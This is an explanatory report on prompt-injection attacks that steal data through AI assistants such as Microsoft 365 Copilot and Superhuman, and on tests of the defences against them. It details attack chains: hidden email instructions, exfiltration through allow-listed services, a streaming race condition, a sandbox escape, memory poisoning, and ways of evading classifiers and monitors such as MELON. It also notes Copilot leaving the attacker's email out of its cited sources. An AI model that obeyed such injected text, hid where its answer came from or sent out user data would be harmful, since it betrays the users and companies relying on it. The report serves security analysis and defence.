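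Microsoft used the CSP to keep data away from unknown servers, but a CSP checks only the servers that the browser itself contacts. Google had made a similar mistake with Bard's CSP in 2023. Microsoft's CSP also allowed Bing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the same researchers used Bing to get data out in one of the ReLeak attacks they published in December 2026.

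Willison (2025) describes the Teams address as an open redirect, which sends the browser on to another site. Ravia writes that the browser would not have followed a redirect when loading an image, so the researchers needed a service that made the request itself. This difference affects the repair, because a stricter browser rule can stop a redirect, but only changing the Teams service or removing it from the list stops Microsoft's own server from passing the data on.

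### How the email stayed out of the answer

Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, so Nora might have noticed a strange email among them. Aim's email asked its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources. Ravia counts these references as a fourth guardrail that the attack defeated. Reddy and Gujral add that the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken image.

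The references were supposed to show which texts had shaped the answer. But the model could leave a source out, and by then the attacker was instructing the model. An application could list every email it had put in the prompt without using the model, but that long list would be less useful to a reader than a short one of the sources the answer relies on.

### The "LLM scope violation"

Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for the central step, in which an outsider's email makes the model use data unrelated to the email. The term applies whenever instructions from an untrusted input make a language model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent.

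He compares this to a weakness in Unix operating systems. Some Unix programs run with their owner's rights no matter who starts them, so a user with few rights can sometimes trick one into opening files the user could not open directly. In EchoLeak, the email had no access to the company's data, but Copilot did. Ravia argues that this breaks the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system should have only the access it needs.

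He hopes the new, narrower name will lead to a specific defence against attacks like EchoLeak, as he says happened with buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. By his account, programmers had long known about these overflows, but once they had a separate name for those in the part of memory called the stack, they could develop the stack canary, which makes most stack overflow attacks impossible. Aim sells a guardrail against scope violations, so it also has a commercial interest in the term.

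Willison sees no need for the term "scope violation". He calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, with the same underlying cause. He is right about that, but the term does describe something a program could check. If the program kept track of where each text came from, it could tell whether an outsider's text and the company's data were about to enter the same prompt. A guardrail that looks for scope violations in the wording of emails would face the same difficulty as the XPIA classifier.

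Ravia also calls EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application. Image leaks that needed no click had existed for two years, but he argues that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot to the malicious text or severely limited what the attacker could take. With EchoLeak, an attacker could take anything in the prompt, including the whole chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved. Reddy and Gujral go further, writing that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak. That understates the earlier working attacks on Bard, Slack AI and Copilot itself, and nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim either.

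### From report to fix

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that he and his colleagues spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked. They found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, found more related problems in May, and completed the fix that month. Both companies published on 11 June.

Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, which is slow for a critical one, though Reddy and Gujral describe its patches as emergency patches. Gruss said the time was on the "(very) high side". He said this type of flaw was so new that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Aim held back its research until the fix was complete.

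Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers before anyone published it, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft told Goldman that no customers had been affected, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the company had found no evidence of an attack. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no known exploitation. Tim Erlin, a strategist at the security company Wallarm, told SiliconANGLE that Microsoft and the researchers seemed to have handled the case well. Any stolen data would have passed through a Microsoft service, so Microsoft was better placed than its customers to look for traces, but the statement Goldman quotes doesn't mention a search.

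Microsoft also says in its security documentation that an injection can reach only the data that the user can. This limits the damage, but less so when the user is a senior manager with access to most of the company's files. Ravia believes no setting available to customers would have prevented the attack. Some settings could have reduced the loss, since companies can label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them, as Microsoft noted in July 2025.

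The public record describes the flaw in one sentence and doesn't describe what the fix changed. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that the patches reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages. They cite no source for either change. Neither they nor Ravia says whether Microsoft altered the Teams service or removed it from the CSP's list.

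The claim about options has some support. Ferreira, in *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat*, reproduces an entry that Microsoft added to its product plans on 15 April 2025, while it was working on the fix. Microsoft said there that administrators would be able to choose which emails Copilot may use for summaries, as "deterministic protection" against injections from unfamiliar domains. It planned to release the control in June.

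### More filters or a different structure

Gruss told Goldman that a lasting fix would need "either ad hoc controls, or a new design" that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data more clearly. Reddy and Gujral recommend both, and rate eight remedies against the steps of the attack. The table shows how they expect each one to affect the last step, the zero-click theft.

| Remedy | How it works | Expected to stop the zero-click theft |
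|---|---|---|
| Prompt partitioning | Tags mark outside text, and the model has orders not to obey it | No |
| Output policy gate | A program checks the answer's format against a permitted set | No |
| Egress monitoring | Detectors look for private data and addresses on their way out | No |
| Provenance gating | Copilot answers from internal sources unless the user asks for others | No |
| URL allow-list or deny-list | A program removes links to domains that are not approved | Yes |
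| Strict CSP | The browser loads images only from the few servers the application needs | Yes |
| Signed media proxy | Images load only through a proxy that requires a signed, expiring address | Yes |
| Human approval | The user confirms risky actions that involve outside content | Yes |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Reddy and Gujral refer at one point to "our tests", but say elsewhere that they ran no experiments and did not reproduce the attack.

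Several of the remedies are more filters with the same weaknesses as the old ones. Reddy and Gujral suggest updating the list of known injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, but Aim's email didn't need such phrases. They also suggest flagging long strings of random-looking characters in the answer as possible encoded data, but Nora's price is only seven digits long and would probably pass. Prompt partitioning, which they call a "hard separation", uses tags and an instruction to the model, so it is a form of spotlighting rather than a structural change. The model can still ignore the tags and the instruction.

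Filters that permit only a short list of things are stronger. A filter that accepted only one form of link, and checked its address, would have removed the reference links even if nobody had anticipated them. Reddy and Gujral also propose removing untrusted addresses from an email before the model reads it. This would have stopped EchoLeak as written, because the email had to contain the address of the attacker's server. However, an attacker might describe an address in words and let the model put it together.

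The controls on network requests don't depend on the wording of the email, but whether they work depends on how they are configured. Reddy and Gujral expect a strict CSP to close the Teams gap, and recommend a list without wildcards that contains only the company's own necessary servers. Teams belongs to Microsoft, and if Copilot needed images from that Teams server, a list without wildcards would still have let the data through. They therefore add restrictions on the proxies. Human approval has a similar problem, because a request to load an image from Teams would look harmless to most users.

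Provenance gating changes the structure most, because it determines which texts can be in a prompt together. Provenance is the record of where a piece of text came from. Copilot would sort its sources by trust and answer each question from only one level, using internal sources unless the user asked for outside ones. It would then never have retrieved the attacker's guide for Nora's question about leave, whatever the guide said. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. This is hard to reconcile with their table, which rates provenance gating as a failure against the theft. For EchoLeak, the text seems more accurate than the table, because the attack could not begin if the email was not in the prompt.

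The rule works less well for a summary of the week's mail, which covers messages from both colleagues and strangers. Copilot could summarise the two groups separately, so that it never processed a stranger's text together with the finance director's. But the outside group would still contain confidential offers from suppliers, and a stranger could write a message designed to steal those.

Microsoft has since built a rule similar to this proposal, which is off by default. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) cites EchoLeak as an example of the threat and describes the setting, which stops Copilot from using any email from outside the organisation. In a test, Copilot could no longer find a message from Google about payments, though it stayed in the inbox. The setting was in public preview by July 2026. Microsoft (2026) first planned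 the general release for July, but Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* now gives February 2027.

Under this rule, the assistant cannot help with mail from customers or suppliers. The rule also covers messages already in the mailbox, so users may suddenly get different answers to the same question. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests that companies could apply it only to likely targets, such as executives. Copilot decides whether a message is external by comparing the sender's domain with a list of the organisation's own domains, so it can treat mail from a sister company as external. It may also miss text that came from outside. If a colleague forwards the trade-fair invitation to Nora, the message comes from her own company's domain but still contains the stranger's paragraph.

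## 2025: filters tested against attackers who know them

Aim's researchers got their email past Microsoft's classifier by wording it so it didn't look like an injection. Many published tests of such filters skip this step and replay a fixed set of known attacks, often written against older models, to count how many succeed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs or optimises the attack to beat it, usually by revising it after each failure.

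Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks makes it look safer than it is. Developers often build the defence using the same attacks or similar ones, so the test resembles the training. Real attackers also have no reason to keep using an attack that fails. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that computer security has long assumed an adversary who knows how the system works. Researchers trying to protect image classifiers from manipulated pictures learned this years ago, when simple variants of known attacks repeatedly broke their published defences. Testing can't prove that a defence is robust, so the best evidence it can provide is that testers tried hard to break the defence and failed.

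### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences in October 2025. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks. Most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the researchers' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

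In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes injections, scores the results and uses the promising attempts to write new ones. In the search version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier injections, and a second model reads what the target did and rates each attempt from 1 to 10. The search makes at most 800 attempts. The reinforcement learning version trains the attacking model on its own results, which makes it more likely to reuse strategies that worked. The researchers also tried using the target's internal calculations to choose characters for the injection, but they consider that method unreliable for language models.

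They ran the search on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks for AI agents (assistants that can act through software tools). The table compares the search's results with those of a fixed attack template from AgentDojo. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defence.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
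|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The problem with fixed tests is clearest with GPT-5 Mini. With no added defence, it resisted the template every time, yet the search succeeded in 75% of cases. Half of those successes took 58 attempts or fewer. Some defences helped, and spotlighting cut the search's success rate to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would close that gap, but they didn't test this.

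Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Many successful injections got around this by presenting their instructions as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. One cited a fake access policy that allowed the assistant to post in a channel only after inviting a new user to the company's Slack workspace and adding that user to another channel. Focusing on the user's request gives the assistant no reason to reject a step that seems to serve it.

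Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are classifiers, and they failed for much the same reason as Microsoft's classifier did in EchoLeak. One injection that got past Protect AI looked like an ordinary office notice about a new company policy of deleting a tracking file after every calendar change. PIGuard and Protect AI also interfered with legitimate tasks. Gemini completed only 39% of them with either filter in place.

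MELON runs the assistant a second time, replacing the user's request with the neutral task of summarising the retrieved text. If the assistant takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from the text rather than the user. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of how MELON works. When the researchers added that description, the search found injections that told the assistant to ignore them when summarising. The injected action then appeared only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

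Data Sentinel also relies on a secret. It instructs a model to repeat a word the attacker isn't supposed to know and to ignore the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has presumably taken control of it. The reinforcement learning attack produced text that let the model repeat the word but still changed the task afterwards.

Defenses that rely on training the model also failed. Against StruQ, the Berkeley method that separates instructions from data, the attack succeeded in every case tested, often by imitating the operator's instructions. Against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained with a successor to SecAlign, the search succeeded 96% of the time, compared with a reported 2% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

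These tests gave the attacker some advantages. For example, the search could use a classifier's confidence score, which a stranger who emails Nora can't see. But a stranger could buy access to the same assistant and practise on it, much as Aim spent about three months studying Copilot. An attack developed on one model may also work on another. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reports that 15% to 50% of the attacks collected in public contests run by the security company Gray Swan transferred between models.

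Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who could watch the assistant's actions while trying their injections. The participants and the search both attempted the same 29 combinations of model, task and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them competed against a single run of the program. Among the individuals who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75%.

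### LLMail-Inject: several defences in front of a mailbox

Nasr and colleagues write that adding more filters doesn't solve the problem, but they published rates for only one defence at a time. Microsoft had already tested a stack of defences in a public challenge that imitated an email assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the challenge, which attracted 839 participants and 461,640 submissions between December 2024 and April 2025. Aim found EchoLeak during the first phase.

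Each participant wrote an email that had to make the assistant send a message to an address the participant had no right to use. In two levels, a simulated user asked for a summary of recent mail. In the other two, the user asked about a topic, and the attacker's email first had to appear in the search results. In the last level, which was close to Nora's situation, the user asked about a budget, and the injection had to make the assistant send out a profit forecast from somebody else's email.

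Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which steps of each attempt had worked, but they couldn't see the assistant's answers. They faced one of four defences, or all of them together:

- spotlighting, with random markers;
- Microsoft's Prompt Shield classifier;
- a language model asked to judge whether the email contained an injection;
- TaskTracker, which compares the assistant's internal activations before and after it reads the email, to detect a change of task.

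The organisers set the detectors to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails. At exactly 5%, a detector would flag two of Nora's forty messages each week.

Fewer than 1% of submissions in the first phase succeeded from start to finish. Disguising an instruction well enough to evade the detectors often kept the assistant from acting on it too. The assistant called its email tool for 19% of the submissions that the detectors caught, but for only 4% of those they missed. Some submissions still evaded the detectors and got the assistant to act. One was a casual reminder from a supposed colleague, who was in trouble with the boss and offered pizza and beer in return for sending a confirmation.

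The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of safety, because every failed draft lowers it. So Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted the teams that eventually solved a level. On the budget level, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the assistant, 60% of teams beat the classifier, 53% beat spotlighting, 44% beat TaskTracker, 32% beat the judge, and 17% beat all four used together.

The stack was clearly better than any single defence in it. But if success against each defence had been independent of success against the others, only about 4% of teams would have beaten all four, and the actual share was higher. This may be partly because stronger teams were more likely to attempt the hardest version, but it would also happen if teams that could beat one defence tended to be good at beating the rest.

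For the second phase, Microsoft updated its classifier and the judge's prompt, and added a blocklist of earlier attacks and their paraphrases. After that, nobody beat the full stack on GPT-4o mini. This is the best result for layered guardrails in any of these tests, and the attackers knew the defences. But the second phase lasted only five weeks and used only the two summary levels, and Microsoft made the changes all at once, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

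The judge was much harder to beat than the classifier. Teams that eventually succeeded needed an average of 506 attempts to beat the judge for the first time, compared with 89 for the classifier. When the organisers later replayed the 25,323 first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool, the classifier caught 60% to 68% of them, depending on the version, and the judge caught 99.4%. The judge, the classifier and TaskTracker together caught 99.8%, missing about fifty. Running a full language model on every incoming email also costs much more than running a small classifier.

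Some newer models looked less safe against the collection than on older tests. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded less than 5% of the time on earlier benchmarks, but those from the challenge succeeded 32% of the time. For GPT-5, set to reason at length, the rate was at most 0.2% on other agent benchmarks and 22.8% on the challenge attacks. Those attacks were a fixed set by then, and nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.

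### Defences that seemed to make matters worse

In April 2026, Zhu, Dong and colleagues reported in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* that some defences had increased the number of successful attacks. They tested small open models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where an attacker might inject an instruction to transfer money. Without a defence, attacks on Alibaba's Qwen-3-14B succeeded in 81.9% of 576 cases. All six defences raised that rate. Prompt sandwiching raised it the least, to 83.0%, and spotlighting the most, to 88.7%, or 39 more cases than with no defence.

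Zhu and colleagues suggest that the added text distracts the model. That might explain spotlighting, which changes what the model reads and gives it more rules to follow. It is less convincing for keyword filtering, which also raised the attack success rate, to 86.5%, so some of these differences may be due to chance. On Mistral-7B, attackers succeeded in almost every case even without a defence, so adding one could hardly have raised the rate. The study used fixed attacks, and the finding may not apply to larger models.

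The contest held by Nasr and colleagues produced a similar pattern. With spotlighting, 43.7% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, up from 28.8% without it. On Grok 4, spotlighting reduced the rate from 10.9% to 2.7%. The rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was also higher with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). A classifier that only blocks text can't make the model more likely to follow injected instructions, so the contestants probably put more effort or skill into some challenges than others.

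Zhu and colleagues recommend a detector that reads the model's internal states instead of its text. On Qwen-3-14B, it identified 97% of hijacked runs while raising a false alarm on 5% of the others. But they trained and tested it on the same four kinds of attack, so the result doesn't measure how it would perform against someone trying to evade it.

Training on more attacks can also leave a model weaker than training on fewer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They attacked the small model Qwen3-4B with two automated tools, which found 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks, and then retrained the model separately on each set. In the worst of three new attacks, the model trained on the larger set failed in 19 of 40 cases, compared with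 11 for the other model. The larger set produced the weaker model in three of the four set-ups they tried.

The researchers think the larger collection contained many rewordings of a few tricks. They built PIPETTE, a system that sorts working attacks by technique and rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques. It then trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Known attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against agents trained this way.

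They also ran an adaptive test, in which attackers could rewrite their injections about 250 times. The researchers chose 40 cases where simple attacks already worked on the untrained model, and the adaptive attackers succeeded in up to 10% of them. This is a much better result than those of the twelve earlier defences. But up to four attacks still succeeded, and the attackers had less than a third of the attempts that Nasr and colleagues allowed. PIPETTE didn't make the agent overcautious. Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks after training, compared with 62% before.

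### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who can email Nora once can usually email her again, so the success rate after many attempts is more informative than the rate after one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives both rates for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. On a Gray Swan benchmark of strong injections, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Opus 4.5 did better than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, against which attackers' success rates reached up to 92%.

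If every attempt independently had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 4.7%, that gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower because some cases are much harder than others. Repeated attempts soon succeed on the easy cases but add little on those the model almost always resists.

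A simple assumption, that there are only two kinds of case, fits the figures well. Suppose an attacker has a 7.5% chance of success on each attempt in 63% of cases, and no chance in the other 37%. The overall success rates are then 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Real cases surely don't divide so neatly, and other assumptions would fit these three numbers as well. But the example shows how a model can resist more than 95% of single attempts while an attacker who keeps trying succeeds in most cases.

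### The current models

Resistance to prompt injection improved a great deal in 2026. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (The Decoder) reports that attackers given fifteen attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (thespacelab.tv, 2026) reports a success rate of 0.2% against Opus 5 after one attempt and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after fifteen. The test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios.

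Gray Swan has since tested newer models, and it launched a public tracker of its tests in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two of Google's models did best on prompt injection. Attackers succeeded within fifteen attacks 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models were close behind. Some open models did far worse. Attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that runs its own mail assistant on an open model can't assume it is as well protected as it would be with a leading closed model.

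*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures from October. GPT-6 Sol, which GPT-6.2 Sol has since succeeded, resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones. The indirect figure can't be compared with Google's or Anthropic's to decide which model is safest because, as VentureBeat points out, the laboratories report results from different tests. Gray Swan has also revised its benchmark, so its December figures may not be comparable with the earlier ones for Opus 5.

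Gray Swan's tests are harder than template attacks such as AgentDojo's. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* takes its attacks from public contests and keeps the test items private so developers can't train on them. But when Gray Swan runs old attacks on a new model, nobody has adapted them to that model. In a contest whose results Gray Swan published in March 2026, 464 participants attacked models directly, making more than 272,000 attempts to hijack an agent without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that none of the 13 leading models resisted every attack.

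Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent with and without guardrails around the model. Against the model alone, 3.7% of attacks succeeded. None succeeded in 129 scenarios once Anthropic turned on Auto Mode, which scans incoming text for injections and checks risky actions before the agent takes them.

In August 2026, Johann Rehberger tested Auto Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) compares his results with those of a firm that Anthropic commissioned to test the same feature. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Even if all 720 runs were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, and that limit would apply only to attacks like the firm's. Rehberger wrote an attack specifically for Claude Code that began with an ordinary request to summarise a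 web page. It worked 60% to 80% of the time in a small number of trials.

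## 2026: new chains through assistants that had been repaired

Models became much harder to hijack in 2026, but researchers kept finding ways to steal data from the products built on them. They published attacks on the mail program Superhuman in January and on Microsoft 365 Copilot in June and December. Both products had a CSP, and in each attack the data left through a service that the CSP allowed, as it had with Bard in 2023 and EchoLeak in 2025.

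### Superhuman: an image that submits a form

Superhuman has an assistant that searches and summarises the user's mail. Grammarly had recently bought Superhuman when the security company PromptArmor examined the combined products in December 2025. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack that began when a user asked for a summary of recent mail. The assistant fetched the emails from the last hour, including an unopened one that contained an injection. PromptArmor wrote the injection in white on a white background but notes that visible text would also have worked.

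The email said the user must be able to give feedback on the search results, and it gave the address of an online form. It instructed the assistant to add the contents of the other emails to that address and display the result as a Markdown image. Like the injections that beat prompt sandwiching, this one presented the theft as a step in the user's task.

Superhuman's CSP would have blocked an image from an unknown server, but it allowed docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. Anyone can create a form there and read the answers submitted to it. The creator can also make a link that contains answers and submits them when opened. The "image" address was such a link, with the emails as the answers, so when the browser tried to load it, Google added the emails to the attacker's form responses.

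According to SoylentNews, Copilot and most other assistants have a guardrail that keeps them from submitting web forms, because a form can carry data out. That guardrail wouldn't help here, since the assistant only wrote an image address and the browser submitted the form.

Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, traces the leak to the CSP rule and to the way Google Forms saves data it receives in a GET request. Browsers use GET requests to fetch pages and images, and by convention these requests change nothing on the server. Superhuman's rule would have been safer if every service on docs.google.com had followed that convention. The attacker needed only a form, which takes no programming, whereas Rehberger had to write a small program and host it with Google to attack Bard.

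The leak was also much larger than the early ones. PromptArmor extracted the full text of several emails in one answer, including financial, legal and medical information. In another test, a single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

PromptArmor found a second way to get data out of the same program. The assistant could open any web address, for example to answer questions about the news. An injection could therefore make it visit the attacker's server with data from the inbox in the address. This didn't require an image or an allowed domain, so correcting the CSP alone would not have protected the mailbox.

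Two related products displayed images from any server. One was Superhuman Go, an assistant that reads the web page a user has open and can connect to services such as Gmail. In PromptArmor's test, a user viewing a page of customer reviews asked whether anything in their email would help them respond to the negative ones. The page included an injection, and the answer had a one-pixel grey image whose address contained revenue and cost figures from an email.

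Grammarly's document editor had the same flaw, but PromptArmor considered it less dangerous there. The editor's assistant seemed to read only the open document and the user's questions, so it would rarely process private data and a stranger's text together. Superhuman Go had all three capabilities in Willison's lethal trifecta, while the editor usually lacked one.

PromptArmor reported the first flaws on the evening of Friday 5 December. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday, which protected customers while it worked on the repair, and released a first patch on Tuesday. It patched further products on 18 December. PromptArmor reported more problems on 5 January, Superhuman released more patches on 11 January, and the findings came out the next day.

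### SearchLeak: a safeguard that ran too late

On 15 June 2026 the data security company Varonis published an attack on Copilot's Enterprise Search, which answers questions using a company's emails, meetings and files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three weaknesses, all of which the attack needed.

The first was in the search page's address, which can include a query so that a link opens the page with the search already filled in. Copilot treated the query as a prompt and acted on it as soon as the page opened. An attacker could write instructions into a link and send it to an employee by email or chat. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so tools that block phishing links let it through.

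This differs from indirect prompt injection because the attacker's instructions are in the prompt itself rather than in something Copilot reads for the user. A guardrail that checks only retrieved text would miss them. Bing Chat's guardrail had the opposite gap in 2023 because it checked only what users typed.

The instructions told Copilot to find an email and put its title in the address of an HTML image. Microsoft's safeguard against this wrapped Copilot's answer in a code block, which makes a browser show HTML as plain text instead of acting on it. But the safeguard ran only when the answer was complete, and Copilot, like most assistants, displays its answer as it generates it. The browser requested the image as soon as the image code arrived, before the code block was added.

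Programmers call this a race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. Copilot's link redaction failed against EchoLeak because it didn't recognise an unusual way of writing a link. The code block covered the whole answer, so it didn't have to recognise anything, but it came too late.

The browser would still have refused to load an image from the attacker's server, but Copilot's CSP allowed every address under bing.com. Bing can search for pictures similar to one the user supplies, and if the user supplies a web address, Bing's servers fetch the picture from it. The image address in Copilot's answer therefore pointed to Bing and contained a second address, on the attacker's server, that included the email's title. Bing then requested this second address.

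This is a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets someone else's server to send a request. Varonis notes that such flaws have existed for more than a decade. Aim had used a Teams service in the same way for EchoLeak, when Bing was already on Copilot's allow-list.

Services often put login codes in the titles of their emails, and Varonis used such a code as its example. An attacker who already had the victim's password could use the code to get into the account. The search also covered calendars and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's storage services.

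Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, its highest severity rating. In the public record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), SearchLeak scores only 6.5 out of 10, partly because the victim has to click. If the attack needed no click and the other entries in the record stayed the same, it would score 7.5, the same score the US standards institute gave EchoLeak.

Microsoft had patched SearchLeak by the time Varonis published it. Varonis doesn't explain which of the three weaknesses Microsoft repaired, and repairing any one would have stopped the attack as described. Varonis advises companies to clean each piece of an answer as it appears on the screen, and to check their allow-lists for services that fetch addresses supplied by a user. It also suggests monitoring for search links that contain HTML or instructions to put data in image addresses. That would catch copies of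 SearchLeak, but an attacker could word the instructions differently.

### Reprompt and CoSnitch: two more attacks by link

Varonis had first found the prompt-in-a-link technique in Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and called that attack Reprompt. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that one click was enough to steal the user's name, location and details of events from the chat history. The attack continued even if the user closed the chat. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by mid-January.

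The technique also worked in Enterprise Search, which surprised the researchers because they expected the business version to have stronger guardrails. Microsoft had repaired one product but left a similar vulnerability in another, much as Google had protected Bard in 2023 but left AI Studio without a CSP for images.

Varonis found a third attack, CoSnitch, largely by asking Copilot about itself. When Copilot refused a request, it explained why, and the researchers used each explanation to decide what to try next. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes how this led to a link that made Copilot run a prompt as soon as the victim clicked it. At first this exposed only what the victim had told Copilot, but the prompt could also take data from Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar if the victim had connected them.

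Another part of CoSnitch did use summarised content. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page that Varonis had prepared, Copilot saved the attacker's instructions in its permanent memory. They stayed there after the user changed passwords or logged out of every device, because neither step clears the assistant's memory. Greshake and colleagues had shown a similar effect with their mock assistant in 2023. Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025. Microsoft rated its severity 8.8 out of 10 and patched it on its own servers, so users had nothing to install.

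### ReLeak: three ways out of Copilot

On 3 December 2026, the team that discovered EchoLeak published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). The team has been part of Cato AI Labs since the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025.

All three attacks start as EchoLeak did, with an email that Copilot retrieves when the employee asks an ordinary question. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft's XPIA protections did not stop them. Antipov (2026) writes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that Copilot could still mistake an outsider's instructions for part of its work, even though Microsoft had changed its defences since EchoLeak. The three attacks differ in how they get the data out.

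In one chain, Copilot put confidential data in an image's address, the browser loaded the image without a click, and Bing's servers passed the data to the attacker.

Another chain used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint, where other Microsoft software processes new files in the background. The email made Copilot save a file containing a link with the stolen data in its address. The background software opened the link without the employee having to open the file, and the data reached the attacker's server one to eight minutes after the chat had ended. If Nora had asked about her leave and then shut her laptop, the €4.2 million price limit could still have left the company afterwards.

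The most direct route was through Copilot's code interpreter, which writes small Python programs and runs them in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate programs from everything else. Microsoft's documentation guarantees that no network traffic can enter or leave the sandbox, but the researchers found ways around the restriction, and a Python program sent the data straight to their server. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences such as this isolation to classifiers, but here the isolation also failed.

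A CSP could have affected only the image route, because the other two did not involve the browser. Microsoft's servers opened the link in the document, and the sandbox sent its own request. Each route worked independently, so closing one would have left the other two open. Cato's researchers thought an attacker could combine them but did not demonstrate all three together.

SearchLeak had also used Bing, and Microsoft had patched it by mid-June. Cato reported its three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so an image request could still carry data out through Bing at least six weeks after that patch. Antipov calls the two channels similar, but neither he nor Infosecurity Magazine names the Bing service that ReLeak used. It may have been another Bing service that fetches outside addresses, or the same picture search if Microsoft had stopped SearchLeak by repairing the search link or the late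 code block. In both cases the CSP still let the browser send the request to Bing.

Cato's researchers found the flaws with the help of AI agents, which they directed to write test prompts, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempts. Nasr and colleagues had used a similar loop against published defences in 2025, but Cato ran theirs against a commercial product in use. CoSnitch had already shown how much an attacker can learn from the reasons Copilot gives for refusing, and software can read those reasons much faster than a person.

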